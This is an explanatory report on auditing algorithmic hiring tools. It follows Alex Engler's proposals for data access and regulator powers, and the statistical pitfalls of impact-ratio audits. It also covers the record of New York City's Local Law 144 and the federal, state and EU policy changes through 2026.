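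Engler agreed that nobody could audit every model. He wanted a random sample, or separate random samples of different types of model, such as those for salespeople and those for customer service staff. This would catch a vendor that shows the auditor only its best models.

Engler didn't say how large the sample should be, and a small one can easily miss a problem. Suppose 10.6% of positions have a disparity, as in the Pymetrics data. An auditor who picks seven positions at random has about a 46% chance (0.894⁷) of picking none with a disparity. Getting that chance below 5% would take 27 positions.

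#### Access to data, code and models

Engler wanted auditors to have "unrestricted access to some combination of the data, code, and trained models." Vendors would have to keep old versions for auditors but wouldn't have to publish them. An auditor with this access could discover, for example, that the code doesn't do what the documentation describes.

Others think an auditor needs less access. Frida Polli of Pymetrics compared bias testing to emissions testing, in which the inspector doesn't need to understand the engine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them feed a model any inputs and see the outputs, but not see how it works inside. This protects trade secrets and is cheap enough to repeat often. They acknowledge that it can't reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed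 good practice, but they think full access is often unnecessary.

For hiring tools, Engler's demand for data seems harder to give up than his demand for code. An auditor with black-box access can see how a model scores invented applicants, but she needs the applicant records to calculate a real impact ratio, because the ratio depends on who applied.

#### No presumption of good faith

Auditors should look for signs that a company has manipulated its data, code or models, and should try to verify what it tells them. Raji and colleagues cite research on audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. The Pymetrics audit falls short on verification, because the auditors assumed that the company really used the code it gave them.

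Engler also wanted auditors to check how a vendor cleans its data and whether its training data include enough successful employees from each group. He wanted them to examine software the vendor got from someone else, too. If a vendor bought a transcription model that was biased against some accents, for example, the bias would not show up in the vendor's own code.

#### Tests of the model

The auditor should examine how the model ranks applicants and publish actual selection statistics, since a "pass" could mean an impact ratio of 0.81 or 1. She should also test the model on historical data, for instance to see whether good female employees score as well as good male employees. A model could recommend equal numbers of men and women but pass over the best women for weaker ones, and selection rates alone wouldn't reveal this.

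The auditor should find out whether the model uses race, sex or variables that stand in for them. She should also look at combinations of groups. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply. Fifty people from each of the first three groups advance, but only 30 Black women do. Women have a selection rate of 0.4, against 0.5 for men, so their impact ratio is 0.8 and the tool passes. The same is true of Black applicants compared with white applicants. But the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other three groups is 0.6.

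An auditor can use invented data to test whether the vendor's safeguards would catch a bad model, and how the software treats people unlike anyone in its training data, including some people with disabilities. Because models change over time, the auditor should also recommend how soon to repeat the audit.

Finally, she should question the outcome the model predicts. In Engler's sales example, suppose good leads produce a sale 20% of the time and bad leads 10%. A manager gives a salesman 80 good leads and 20 bad ones, and gives an equally skilled saleswoman 20 good and 80 bad. He makes 18 sales and she makes 12. If the manager does this throughout the department, a model trained to predict sales will give higher scores to applicants who resemble the men.

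Most of the other tests could miss this. The code may work perfectly, and the model may predict sales accurately. Comparing good male and female employees doesn't help much if "good" means high sales, because the saleswoman won't count as good. Selection rates might reveal a gap, but the vendor could adjust the model until it passed the four-fifths rule, even though it still predicted the wrong thing. The auditor has to ask how the employer hands out leads, and might then suggest comparing each person's sales with the sales expected from their leads, which would show that these two employees are equally good.

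### Whether the tool measures what it claims

Sloane and colleagues object that audits usually accept the idea behind a tool and check only whether it works as intended. Suppose software is supposed to judge trustworthiness from facial expressions. An auditor might find identical selection rates for every group, but if facial expressions don't indicate trustworthiness, the software is still useless. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine construct validity, which is roughly whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

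They propose that auditors record seven things about a tool: its name, the hiring stage where employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption behind it, and where that assumption came from. For Pymetrics, they identify the assumption that playing games predicts success at work, and trace it to the eugenicist idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but only data on how people later perform in the job could show whether the games work.

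Some validity tests don't require the vendor's help. If a vendor claims that its tool measures a stable personality trait, the tool should give an applicant the same score when she submits the same résumé as a different type of file. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* develops this approach. Failing such a test casts serious doubt on the tool's validity, but passing proves little, because a score can be stable without measuring personality.

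Engler's criteria partly answer the objection. He wanted auditors to question the predicted outcome, which is a validity test of sorts, and to check advertising claims. But he did not explicitly require evidence that applicants with high scores go on to do the job better.

He may have thought this unnecessary. Elsewhere in the Brookings paper, he wrote that hiring models are "definitionally predictive" because they use supervised machine learning. This is wrong, or at least too generous to vendors, because a model that fits the employees in its training data may predict very little about new applicants.

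## Giving regulators the power to audit, and what has happened since

Engler thought the government should be able to audit hiring software itself, and in his 2021 paper for the Brookings Institution he proposed that the EEOC do most of this work. The agency seemed to have started preparing for such audits in late 2016, but he could not tell whether it had continued under the first Trump administration.

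### What Engler asked for

Engler asked the EEOC to work out how far it could go in demanding company data when someone files a discrimination charge. Ten senators had recently asked the agency about its power to investigate the companies that build and use hiring algorithms. He also suggested requiring companies to store their data, code and models. Otherwise, a vendor could retrain its model every month and delete the old version, and by the time a rejected applicant complained, nobody could check how the software had scored her.

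He thought the agency might need more technical staff, and he wanted it to announce that its own audits would look at more than selection rates. He said the Department of Labor's office for federal contractors could make sure government contracts went only to hiring software companies with compelling evidence that their results were unbiased. He also asked the EEOC to find ways to make civil suits more effective, but didn't suggest any.

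In his 2023 testimony, Engler told the agency to hire algorithmic auditors and to examine software that sets pay, assigns tasks or decides whom to fire, as well as hiring software. He also wanted it to obtain and test vendors' products before it had any case to bring. His model was a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, that tests face recognition software and publishes the results.

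Employers could then compare vendors on more than their advertising. But hiring software would be harder to test than face recognition, where a tester can know whether two photographs show the same person. There is no agreed answer to which of two applicants would do a job better. Vendors that build a separate model for each client would also need more than one test.

Later in 2023, in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, Engler proposed that Congress give regulators two new powers. He pointed out that the EEOC could not directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor for building and selling a biased tool, and that several agencies lacked the power to review a whole market.

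One proposed power was the administrative subpoena, an order an agency issues to make someone testify or hand over documents. It would cover data, code, trained models and staff interviews, and agencies could send one to the vendor as well as the employer. The EEOC could use it to audit a single product or to study every résumé screener on the market. The agency would have to protect personal data and avoid disclosing trade secrets.

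The other was a power to write binding rules for a whole category of algorithms. The agency would have to show that the category put something important at risk, such as access to jobs, and that it fell within the agency's existing responsibilities. The category would also have to affect enough people, and Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000, or 25% of a specific group, such as one occupation. The rules could set standards for accuracy and discrimination, and require companies to keep their models.

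The agency would use subpoenas to learn how the products work. It would then write the rules and use more subpoenas to check that companies obeyed them. A vendor could no longer refuse access or show the auditor only its best models.

Engler acknowledged that this would be slow. He cited a government study which found that 16 federal rules had taken four years on average, and warned that a new administration could interrupt the process. He thought updating each civil rights law individually would be better but might be politically impossible. His plan also didn't provide the staff agencies would need.

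### The defense that a tool predicts

Engler also wanted the EEOC to change the Uniform Guidelines, which let an employer defend a tool that has a disparate impact by showing that the tool is valid. He cited Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas in arguing that this defense made no sense for machine learning tools, which he considered predictive by definition. He wrote that "little to no oversight can occur" unless the provision changed.

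But a good fit to the training data can be luck. Suppose a vendor has records on 20 employees and tries 1,000 measurements that have nothing to do with the job. Each one sorts people into good and bad employees as randomly as a coin toss. Each has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of the 20 right, so around six of the 1,000 will look at least 80% accurate. Those six will be right about half the time with new applicants.

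Data scientists guard against this by testing a model on people they left out of the training data. But those people are usually employees too, not applicants the employer turned down. The model may also predict something other than job performance. HireVue's models, for example, predict human reviewers' scores. If the reviewers liked confident speakers, a model could match their scores almost perfectly and still be useless for choosing warehouse staff.

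Engler's objection is stronger when the outcome is biased. In his sales example, the model may predict sales accurately because managers will keep giving the best leads to men. The employer can then use that accuracy to defend a disparity its managers created.

Even then, the law can do more than he implied. Under the guidelines, employers should examine their performance measures for anything that unfairly alters a group's scores. The person suing can also propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model that accounts for the quality of the leads. But she would need the company's data to show this, so Engler's request for access matters more here than his complaint about prediction.

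### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools on candidates in the city to have the tools independently audited every year and post a summary of the results on their websites. Employers must also tell candidates about the tools, including what they assess and how to request an alternative. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

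The law requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. This is more than Pymetrics's auditors did, since they had agreed not to test such combinations. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The auditor also doesn't have to consider age or disability, read any code, or find out whether high scorers do the job better.

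#### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old results.

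Just over half of the audits (53%) contained bad news, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is some evidence against the idea that paid auditors will always produce a clean result, and it may be because the law specifies what they must calculate. But the calculation still left room for choice. The law compares each group with the one that did best, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of audits had at least one that did, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

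Missing data was a more serious problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants.

To see why this matters, suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and 200 of the men and 180 of the women pass. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.45, so the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Now suppose the employer also rejected 100 applicants whose sex it didn't record. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate is really 180 / 500, or 0.36, and the ratio is

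0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72.

The published audit would still report 0.90.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom passed, and the race or sex of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). They calculated these limits for one group at a time, holding the other groups' rates fixed. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8.

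This is close to a worst case because it assumes that everyone with missing information belongs to the same group. When the researchers instead assigned the missing applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. These figures show that many of the published ratios aren't enough to rule out bias, but not how many tools are biased.

The law also prescribes an unsuitable measure for tools that score applicants. The auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median, but employers set their own cutoffs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 6/14, or about 0.43.

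The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores come out roughly even for every group, whatever the actual software does.

Companies still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases." One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

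#### HireVue's later audits

Employers that use HireVue have posted audits by DCI Consulting Group under the law. These audits contain selection rates and impact ratios, which ORCAA's report did not. But Gerchick and colleagues noticed that the audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had many identical numbers and seemed to come from the same analyses.

This may be legal, because an auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The researchers could not establish the cause. Still, someone applying to JetBlue wants to know how the software treats JetBlue's applicants, and the published figures may mostly describe people who applied elsewhere. ORCAA examined one use case that might not represent HireVue's business, while the newer audits may combine so many cases that the average hides a problem at one employer.

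#### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives each factor. For example, the law applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score and 30% each on a résumé review and a phone call. If the employer raises the phone call to 40% and lowers the résumé review to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other factor, and the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply.

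A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarize, found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright's team pointed out that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, since the employer may have decided that its tool was not covered. They called this "null compliance." The 2% figure is hard to interpret because nobody outside these companies knows how many of the other 98% should have published an audit.

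#### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked employers how they used their tools, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective." According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about these tools that the Comptroller made to the city's helpline never reached the department.

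The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits, they found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The 17 were only potential violations, but the gap suggests that the city was not checking very carefully.

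The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

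The first two years of Local Law 144 support Engler's view that audits need a regulator willing to check them. But they are a poor test of his full proposal, because the city required a few statistics, while he wanted auditors to examine data, code and models, and regulators to be able to do the same.

### Federal policy since 2023

In January 2023 Engler praised the EEOC's recent guidance on AI hiring tools and disability. The agency removed its AI guidance from its website two years later, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

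The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would make a biased tool much easier to defend, although Engler had wanted the government to make it harder. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office considers selection procedures "presumptively job-related." An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

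The office also argued that the guidelines push employers to make race-based decisions. This is partly right, since vendors do adjust their models until they pass the four-fifths rule. But the guidelines also set out how an employer should show that a test is related to the job, and withdrawing them would remove that guidance too.

The EEOC had not yet issued the final rule withdrawing the guidelines when the National Law Review reported on it, but planned to do so in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The government's personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

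Engler's data requests have no better prospects. He wanted companies to keep more records, but the EEOC plans to rescind the recordkeeping requirements attached to the guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. In July 2026 the agency also voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the agency has used these reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that they may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the same reports.

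Engler's idea for federal contractors has also suffered a setback. The president rescinded Executive Order 11246, which had been the main legal basis for the contractor office's work against discrimination. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the EEOC links some of its reporting changes to the rescission.

New subpoena powers would have made little difference to an agency with these priorities. Engler's 2023 proposal partly allowed for this, because he suggested that Congress could also let individuals sue to enforce basic rights concerning algorithms. The right to sue now looks like the more important part of the plan.

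### Lawsuits, states and Europe

People can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law, as Littler's *EEOC proposes to rescind all EEO reporting and recordkeeping requirements* points out. The best-known case over hiring software is against Workday, whose products many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him more than 100 times.

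In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that had handed screening over to it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The case may close part of the gap Engler saw in the law's coverage of vendors. A court can also order a company to hand over evidence, which an auditor under contract can't do. The claim concerns age discrimination, which audits under Local Law 144 don't cover. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII doesn't directly address it either, because a separate federal law bans age discrimination. But lawsuits are slow, and Mobley had to sue before he could see how the software worked.

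Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the National Law Review's *States take aim at AI in employment decisions* (2026). These duties apply to employers, so they don't give a regulator the routine access to vendors' models that Engler wanted.

Engler had high hopes for the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when he testified. He expected it to make developers give regulators data and documentation that would allow audits, and to create a public register of AI employment systems. The Act became law in 2024 and classifies hiring software as high-risk. But vendors of hiring tools normally assess their own compliance, so an independent check depends on regulators using their powers. The requirements for hiring software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November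 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Lawmakers have begun to require audits of the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI. Engler did not compare these audits with audits of hiring algorithms in these texts. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern as Engler about auditors who depend financially on the companies they audit. New York City also required yearly audits, but the city missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller found.
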